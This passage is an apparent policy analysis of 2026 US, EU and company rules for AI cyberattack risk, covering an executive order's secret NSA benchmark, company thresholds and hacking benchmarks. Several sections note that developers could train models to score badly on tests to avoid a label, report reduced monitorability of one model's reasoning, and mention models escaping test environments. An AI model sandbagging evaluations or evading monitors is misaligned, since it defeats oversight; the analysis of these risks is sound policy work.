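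The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development meets the definition. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It can also help choose those partners, who get the model early to protect important systems. The order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so it treats these models as useful for defense as well as potentially dangerous.

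The terms are milder than those in an earlier draft, which the White House abandoned two weeks before the signing after industry complained. That draft called for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, with shortening the period and keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

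A test of cyber capability avoids the main faults of compute and spending thresholds because it would cover a small distilled model that hacks well. But the order's test doesn't measure uplift. It has no baseline, so a model could qualify even if a free one did equally well, and it sets no minimum level of harm. These gaps are tolerable when the consequence is an invitation to share the model for a month, but they would be serious if the label led to a suspension.

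The order also gives developers no way to challenge the label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" and that only the later step of handing over access is optional (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about the second point for released models, which the NSA can test like anyone else, but the agency needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased one. The order creates no legal rights against the government, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model would have to rely on some other law.

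The NSA may also want access to models below the threshold. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If it got that access, the threshold would still determine which models get the label, but no longer which models the agency examines.

### The August framework

An official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, but would not describe its contents or say who had seen it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The officials let no one scan or photograph it, so the companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9.

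The public's knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported that a model must be closed-source, have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk to be covered. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review. During that time, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it.

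This definition differs from the order's, which uses cyber ability as the test and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The reported definition excludes open-weight models, and "national security risks" could include biology or surveillance as easily as hacking. One participant described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The classified benchmark may be more specific, but nobody outside the process can tell.

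Excluding open-weight models leaves out Chinese releases such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes as close behind the American leaders. A voluntary program could hardly cover them anyway. A source told Axios that the program depends on companies that want the government's favor, and "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). American open-weight developers could cooperate, and officials said in August that they were considering extending the program to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). Review before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterwards.

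Three hypothetical models show how the triggers differ. The first is a closed model that is poor at hacking, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations by a company with $10 billion in annual revenue and as much in AI spending. The second is an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, which its developer distilled from a stronger model that is good at hacking. The third is a closed model that is good at hacking, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations by a start-up with almost no revenue.

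| Text | Large model, poor at hacking | Distilled open-weight model, good at hacking | Start-up's model, good at hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | All duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and audits | No duties | No framework or audits |
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates it | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
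| Executive Order 14409 as written | Probably outside | Inside, if it passes the NSA's threshold | Inside, if it passes the NSA's threshold |
| August framework as reported | Inside only if it poses another national security risk | Outside | Inside, if "state-of-the-art" |

Only the order as written singles out the two models that hack well. It is also the text that asks least of their developers.

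### Whether the program works as a license

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes the program as an "early look" that alerts the government to security risks. Critics on the left and right say the program still works as a license. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor it was a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Adam Conner makes the fullest case from the left in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

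Conner relies mainly on events in the summer of 2026. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner argues that a company that has watched the government punish a rival will treat a government request as mandatory.

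The evidence supports part of this. OpenAI held back a product for nearly two weeks at officials' request and waited for their approval. But these events all came before the August framework, so they show how the administration was using its influence, not how the framework operates. No law would have penalized OpenAI for refusing, and the export controls rested on a separate power. Conner himself acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

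Even "license" may be too generous a word, because a developer who wants to stay on good terms with this administration has no assurance of readable criteria, a deadline for a decision or a way to appeal a refusal. Companies applying for ordinary licenses usually have all three. Conner points out that the government could secretly favor one political party or one company when it chooses trusted partners. He offers no evidence that it has, but outsiders would struggle to find out without published criteria.

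Secrecy also helps the companies that attended the briefing. Semafor reported that smaller firms may not volunteer for a review they know nothing about. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House left most open-source developers out of the preview. According to Nolan, some of these developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. However, developers outside the program avoid the 30-day wait.

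### What needs to be secret

The White House did not answer Semafor's question about why it is keeping the framework private. There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid the label. The tests may also use unpatched software flaws or techniques from the NSA's own operations, and publishing those would help the attackers the program is meant to stop.

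The reasons for keeping test details secret do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the timetable, the agencies' roles or the criteria for trusted partners. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, keeps its questions secret but publishes its rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should be classified, and suggests pairing secret tests with a public compute or capability screen so that developers know whether to expect a review.

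Secrecy may also extend beyond the order. In a letter that June, Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that the administration had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing body, to stop publishing its findings. If the reports are accurate, the public lost access to these test results just as classified testing began.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the framework and in September received 132 pages, nearly all redacted, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The lawsuit continued. On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. The later voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed in September is not a substitute for publishing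 the framework. It concerns internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on federal agencies, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several. They could catch technical errors, but they would be less convincing judges of whether the government had treated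 a company unfairly. The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would cost little and reveal nothing about the tests.

Others would move the work to a civilian agency. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CAISI lead the evaluations and that Congress define each agency's role by statute. Representative Trahan argues that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian lead would still need help from the NSA, which almost certainly knows more about offensive hacking than CAISI does. That division of labor seems better than the present one, because the NSA would supply the tests and an agency that can explain itself in public would make the decision.

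Congress would have to settle the matter if it wanted to attach penalties to the label. Due process requires fair notice, so a developer facing fines like those in the FRONTIER Act must be able to find out whether the law applies to it. A secret benchmark can work for a voluntary program, but a mandatory program would at least need to notify each covered developer individually, give reasons, and offer some way to contest the decision, perhaps before a judge with a security clearance.

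The public screen that Tech Policy Press suggests would give developers earlier notice, but a screen based on compute would miss distilled models. If the screen used published hacking tests instead, a developer could train its model to score badly, so the NSA would still need to use secret tests to check some models that scored below the threshold.

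## Cyber thresholds written by companies and by the EU code of practice

A coverage trigger determines which developers have duties, while a capability threshold sets how good at hacking a model must be before stronger safeguards begin. SB 53 lets each developer set its own capability threshold. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written soon after the law was signed, a large developer's framework must explain how it defines and assesses the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

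New York's amended RAISE Act leaves the same decision to developers, adding only that the framework must cover "multitiered thresholds". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a developer that breaks its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Neither state penalizes a developer for choosing an undemanding threshold.

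These rules give companies a reason to be vague, because a specific promise is easier to break. In the discussion below the SB 53 summary, one reader worried that the ban on misleading statements would lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk. Another pointed out that companies have to publish frameworks and risk assessments anyway. But a company can fill its framework with words like "significant" and "appropriate" and seldom be caught breaking it.

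### How a developer arrives at a threshold

In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, describes how developers usually set cyber thresholds. A developer starts with the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on infrastructure, and looks at precedents such as NotPetya. It then makes assumptions about the attackers, who range from novices to state-backed groups, and about the skills and tools each would need. It defines the threshold as the AI help that would remove whatever now stops those attackers.

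Two careful developers can follow this method and reach different thresholds, because one may worry about novices and the other about spies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies. The policies use different scales, but under each of them, reaching a capability threshold calls for better protection of the model's weights and limits on its use.

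### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. One is High, which a model reaches if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is attack code for a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

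The High threshold mixes uplift and absolute ability. Its phrase "existing bottlenecks" implies a comparison with what attackers can do now, but its examples describe what the model can do. The Critical threshold, like the NSA's test, measures absolute ability without a baseline, and the ability is the model's own.

OpenAI's biology threshold covers models that give a "novice" meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising with each new model. The cyber thresholds specify neither a person nor a year, although OpenAI does consider the baseline when it chooses which fields to track, since the harm must be "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI.

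When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must protect it from theft and have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before using it widely inside the company, and these are the most relevant to Case C. At Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

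OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). One developer's weak safeguards can therefore lead others to loosen theirs. SB 53 tries to avoid this problem by not counting foundation models as public sources.

### One threshold for two sizes of harm

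OpenAI based these levels on a much larger catastrophe than the one SB 53 defines. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The dollar figure is more than a hundred times SB 53's. An attack as costly as NotPetya, which caused roughly $10 billion in damage, would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall well short of severe harm under the framework.

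On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document to meet its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. It uses the smaller legal figures, 50 deaths or $1 billion, and sorts cyber ability into three tiers:

- **Tier 1:** the model's help is no better than public resources, or gives material technical assistance with known methods of attack.
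- **Tier 2:** the model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks described under High.
- **Tier 3:** the model meets the description of Critical, in almost the same words.

Tier 2 improves on High by specifying whose ability matters. But the tiers otherwise keep the old thresholds, even though the harm they are meant to predict is now at least a hundred times smaller. If OpenAI had derived each document's threshold from the harm it describes, it would probably have set a lower threshold for the smaller harm. A model that gave a gang material help with known methods would reach only Tier 1, yet it might contribute to a $1 billion ransomware attack.

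The document also goes further than SB 53 by defining cyber offense to include help for "malicious actors", wording that comes from the EU code. OpenAI therefore has to assess human-directed attacks such as Case B, which SB 53 probably leaves out.

### Astra reaches the top level

In December 2025, OpenAI was already evaluating each new model as though it could reach the High level, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, reached it.

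On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in a coming model, Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If monitors flagged a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't.

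After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026), the company limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders.

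Whether OpenAI kept to "halt further development" depends on how strictly one reads the phrase. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August under the new controls while other work stopped. OpenAI could argue that the rule applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it started specifying them the day it raised the alarm. On a stricter reading, the safeguards should have existed first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had warned that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

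The episode is some evidence for self-regulation, since OpenAI accepted delays and large costs that no law required. It also shows a weakness, because the same company wrote the standard for Critical safeguards, decided that Astra met it, and stood to profit from the release. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the system card reported a substantial decline in how well monitors could follow the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's August safeguards relied partly on reading that reasoning, so the finding called for an outside opinion.

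OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers the next versions of Astra and Sol and again includes an assessment against the Critical cyber level. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which defines that level, because models were approaching the framework's upper limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

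### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework measures uplift more directly. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Help to any attacker counts, novice or expert. Before releasing such a model widely, Google must argue in a written "safety case" that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and it must protect the model's weights more strongly.

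The February 2025 version had instead set the threshold at help that cut the cost of a high-impact attack to about a tenth. Expected harm is the better measure in principle, because a tenfold saving matters little if the attack was already cheap, but expected harm is harder to test than a saving in time or labor. Google keeps a lower "alert" threshold as an early warning. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the main one.

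By contrast, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had no formal threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to keep studying and said it might respond with staged releases or different levels of access. Version 3, from February 2026, set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model and automated AI research, but still none for cyberattacks. Under a policy like that, Claude Mythos 5.2 has no cyber classification comparable to Astra's. Anthropic put cyber tiers in a separate compliance framework, published for SB 53 in December 2025.

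Anthropic had no cyber threshold when, in April 2026, it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. The company said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this. Outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, nor used the policy to hold Anthropic to account if it had released the model.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, began with a list of outcomes that included an automated break-in at a large company with good defenses, automated discovery of zero-day flaws in popular software before defenders could fix them, and fraud on a scale that did widespread economic damage. A model was "high" risk if it gave significant uplift toward one of these outcomes, and Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk. If a model would uniquely enable one of the outcomes and Meta couldn't reduce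 the risk, the model was "critical" risk and Meta would stop developing it.

"Uniquely" sets a very strict baseline. Once two companies have models that can do the same thing, each can say its own is not unique. Meta has released many open-weight models, whose safeguards are easy to remove, so the choice of baseline matters more for Meta than for a company that only runs its models as an online service.

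| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | What it measures | Whose ability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | Mostly absolute ability | The model, or attackers using it | Security, and safeguards before release and wide internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or runs new kinds of attack | Absolute ability | The model alone | Halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
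| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Adds severe expected harm through high-impact attacks | Uplift | Any attacker | Safety case and stronger security |
| Anthropic, versions 2.2 and 3 | No formal threshold | – | – | Continued study; restrictions at Anthropic's discretion |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant uplift toward a listed outcome ("high"), or uniquely enabling one ("critical") | Uplift | Mostly automated attacks | No release until safeguards lower the risk; at "critical", stop development |

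Case A fits these thresholds poorly, because a chatbot that helps one novice adapt existing ransomware isn't automating an attack or finding new flaws. Google's threshold might cover it if enough novices did the same. Case B fits OpenAI's High level well, because the agent carries out most of the work against 40 companies.

### Cyber offense in the EU code

The EU code of practice names the risk and prescribes the form of the thresholds, but developers set the levels. The code defines cyber offense as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems. A model can create this risk by making it much easier for malicious people to start hacking or by greatly increasing the damage they can do. The definition covers novices and experts, and doesn't depend on how closely a person supervises the attack.

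Signatories define "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks they must always assess. The tiers must be measurable and describe the model's capabilities, though they may also include estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory tests the model, compares the results with the tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in testing and for safeguards that fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not go ahead and must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it.

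OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyber offense matches the Critical level, which Astra has met. To comply with the code's rule about an unreached tier, OpenAI needs a fourth tier. That tier must describe an ability more dangerous than finding serious flaws in many hardened systems without human help. It could, for example, describe a model that can keep control of such systems for months against a government's best defenders.

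A company that signs the code can base its framework on a template. METR (2025) published one that draws mainly on the code, with example language and blanks to fill in. METR said it did not consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. An earlier METR template set the cyber threshold at attacks of a sophistication "typically requiring well-resourced human experts". A company could copy that threshold, but it would still have to decide how to test whether a model meets it.

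Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Developers of models put on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

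Meta declined to sign the voluntary code in 2025, but the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies to every developer of a covered model. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission can therefore challenge a weak threshold by arguing that the developer has not properly reduced the risk. California's attorney general can't make a similar argument under SB 53 if the company followed its own framework.

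### What minimum requirements and verifiers would add

The FRONTIER Act would also leave the first draft of the thresholds to developers. But within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. These requirements could fix some faults in the present frameworks, for example by making each developer state a baseline and treat novices and experts separately. It is less clear that the official could set the threshold itself, since the summary describes the rulemaking power as "narrow".

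The bill would require every large developer to undergo an annual audit of whether it complied with the law and its own framework. An auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the threshold in it was weak. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess continuously whether their safeguards are good enough. This verifier would see unredacted records and would not have to judge safety by the company's own thresholds. In Astra's case, it could have asked whether monitoring still worked well enough to justify the release.

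Supporters make a reasonable case for verifiers. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government opinion article on an earlier proposal, argued that they would have the expertise to judge whether a company's practices were "real and effective". Government agencies have struggled to hire people with that expertise at government salaries. But developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as companies do with financial auditors. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent. *Congress moves at tech pace* connects this provision with lessons from finance. The Under Secretary's power to license verifiers matters more, because reporting that developers have captured the verifiers wouldn't fix the problem.

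The Institute for Security and Technology also pointed out that a similar federal proposal relied on certified assessors who "do not yet exist". It feared that Congress would override state laws quickly and take years to build their replacement. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until the minimum requirements take effect and enough verifiers have licenses.

### Proposals for government hazard levels

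Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would no longer let companies set the thresholds. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for legislation. Under the proposal described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The standards would cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents that escape secure testing environments. A developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that the model met the standards. NIST would write separate standards for open-source models.

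The following week, Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds asked the Trump administration to set safety standards and test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape test environments (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Part of her approach thus gained bipartisan support.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models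 and facilities, and review safeguards while each model was still in development.

The proposal bases its scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Both analogies work better for choosing safeguards than for measuring danger. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and a kilogram of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is today. An AI model becomes more dangerous when someone gives it better tools and less dangerous when defenders fix the flaws it can find. Officials would therefore have to review a model's cyber level regularly, even if its developer had not changed it.

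The proposal's best idea is to check the scale against real incidents. Officials could ask whether the draft levels would have required adequate isolation for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion before the test began. If not, they would know the scale was wrong before any company had to rely on it.

Examiners embedded at an AI company would see problems earlier than an annual auditor, but they would also need the power to stop a test or delay a release. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 failure concluded that supervisors had found serious weaknesses before the bank failed but did not make it fix them in time.

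### Who should write the thresholds

Companies know their models best and can revise a threshold in weeks. Google DeepMind replaced its cyber threshold within seven months in 2025, while a federal agency often takes longer than that to propose a rule. A government standard written in early 2025 might have focused on chatbots that explain hacking and left out agents that carry it out. A mistaken federal threshold would also bind every company, whereas companies that set their own can adopt a rival's better one.

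The companies' thresholds are hard to compare. The developers of Claude and Gemini use other scales or none, so Astra's Critical rating doesn't mean that it hacks better than their models. The quality of company safety work also varies widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, where the rules are strictest. The index comes from an advocacy group and covers more than cyber risk, but it is a reason to doubt that companies will adopt good safety practices without being required to.

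A common scale would also reduce the competitive pressure behind OpenAI's escape clause, since rivals in the same market would have to meet the same requirements. Developers would know in advance what a court or agency expects, as long as there is only one scale. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could be good for consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws and prevents a costly patchwork.

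Some developers now want the government to do more of this work. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It said governments should set the standards, building on industry practice but "retaining authority" over the requirements. Microsoft's support weakens the claim that government standards are unworkable, but it does not prove that they are wise, since a large company may find such rules easier to comply with than its smaller competitors would.

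It would be most sensible for the government to write the definitions and for developers to do most of the testing. NIST could start with OpenAI's two levels, add a level for help to novices, and state a baseline year for each. Developers could set stricter thresholds, and outside verifiers could repeat the most important tests. Adapting OpenAI's levels would take less time than inventing a scale, and Astra's classification could then be compared with those of other companies' models. NIST would still have to decide which test results put a model at each level, and the wording of "High" and "Critical" gives little guidance on that.

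## Testing what a model can do in an attack

Testers decide whether a model has reached a level such as OpenAI's High or Critical by giving it hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. The tasks range from puzzles that a skilled person solves in minutes to simulated company networks that take days to break into. Realistic tasks are the most informative, but they are slow to build and expensive to run. Testers therefore have few of them, which often makes the scores less precise than those from simpler tasks.

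### Puzzles with a hidden flag

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the designer builds a weakness into a small system and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. The model gets a computer to work on and the puzzle's files or access to a running copy of the system. It solves the puzzle if it submits the correct flag, and its score is the share of puzzles it solves.

*Cybench* (2024), a benchmark from Stanford University, has 40 professional-level puzzles from four hacking competitions. Models of the time failed most of them, so the researchers also divided each puzzle into smaller steps to see how far a model got. Without those steps, the models solved only puzzles that human teams had solved in 11 minutes or less, while the hardest had taken a team almost 25 hours. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all the puzzles, so Cybench no longer separates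 the leading models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a larger set of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent, Mythos Preview 68.6 percent and the older GPT-5.4 52.4 percent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). With so few tasks, the 2.8-point gap between the top two could easily be chance.

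### Flaws in real software

Security puzzles are designed to contain a weakness. Benchmarks built from real software are closer to an attacker's work, although most still use known flaws.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, the model gets a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. Success shows that the model analyzed the flaw correctly, but triggering a flaw often only crashes the program.

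*ExploitGym* (2026), the benchmark behind the intrusion at Hugging Face, tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Its flaws come from ordinary programs, a browser component and the core of the Linux operating system, and testers can vary the software defenses. ExploitBench also measures whether a model can build a complete exploit from a given flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) adds defensive tasks, testing whether a model can find a flaw, show that it is real and write a fix. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects.

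Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, goes further with a benchmark called FrontierCyber. The model gets a security goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no known route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model reached 86 of 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. Astra also found several previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

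Neither model met any goal that Irregular had rated "Elite". Below that tier, the ratings were a poor guide to how often the models succeeded. Astra met 63 percent of the Easy goals, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, while Sol did slightly better on Hard goals than on Easy ones. Tasks that experts rate as hard may not be hard for a model, so a legal threshold based on such tasks could be easier to reach than legislators intended.

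### Attacks on a simulated network

A real intrusion requires many steps in the right order, and one failure can end it. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out such a sequence on a simulated network. The model typically starts with a foothold inside the network and succeeds if it reaches a final goal, such as control of the whole network. Testers also record how many steps it completed.

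AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step cyber range "The Last Ones". In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no model had finished before.

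Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate from 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. For 6 in 10, the range is 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that these results alone do not prove the later version was better at The Last Ones, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that likely.

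AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges had weak points planted for models to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

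AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its 12 successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 74 percent under the same conditions.

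The table shows how much the results of OpenAI's models changed between the summer and September 2026. The figures for ExploitBench and ExploitGym come from OpenAI and are collected in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 tasks | 11.5% | 39% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |
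| CyScenarioBench (Irregular's multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The original ExploitBench can no longer measure further improvement. Success rates on Zero Energy can't rank the two Astra models, though the models still differ there in time and cost. Stronger models have the most room to score higher on FrontierCyber, ExploitGym and the newer ExploitBench tasks.

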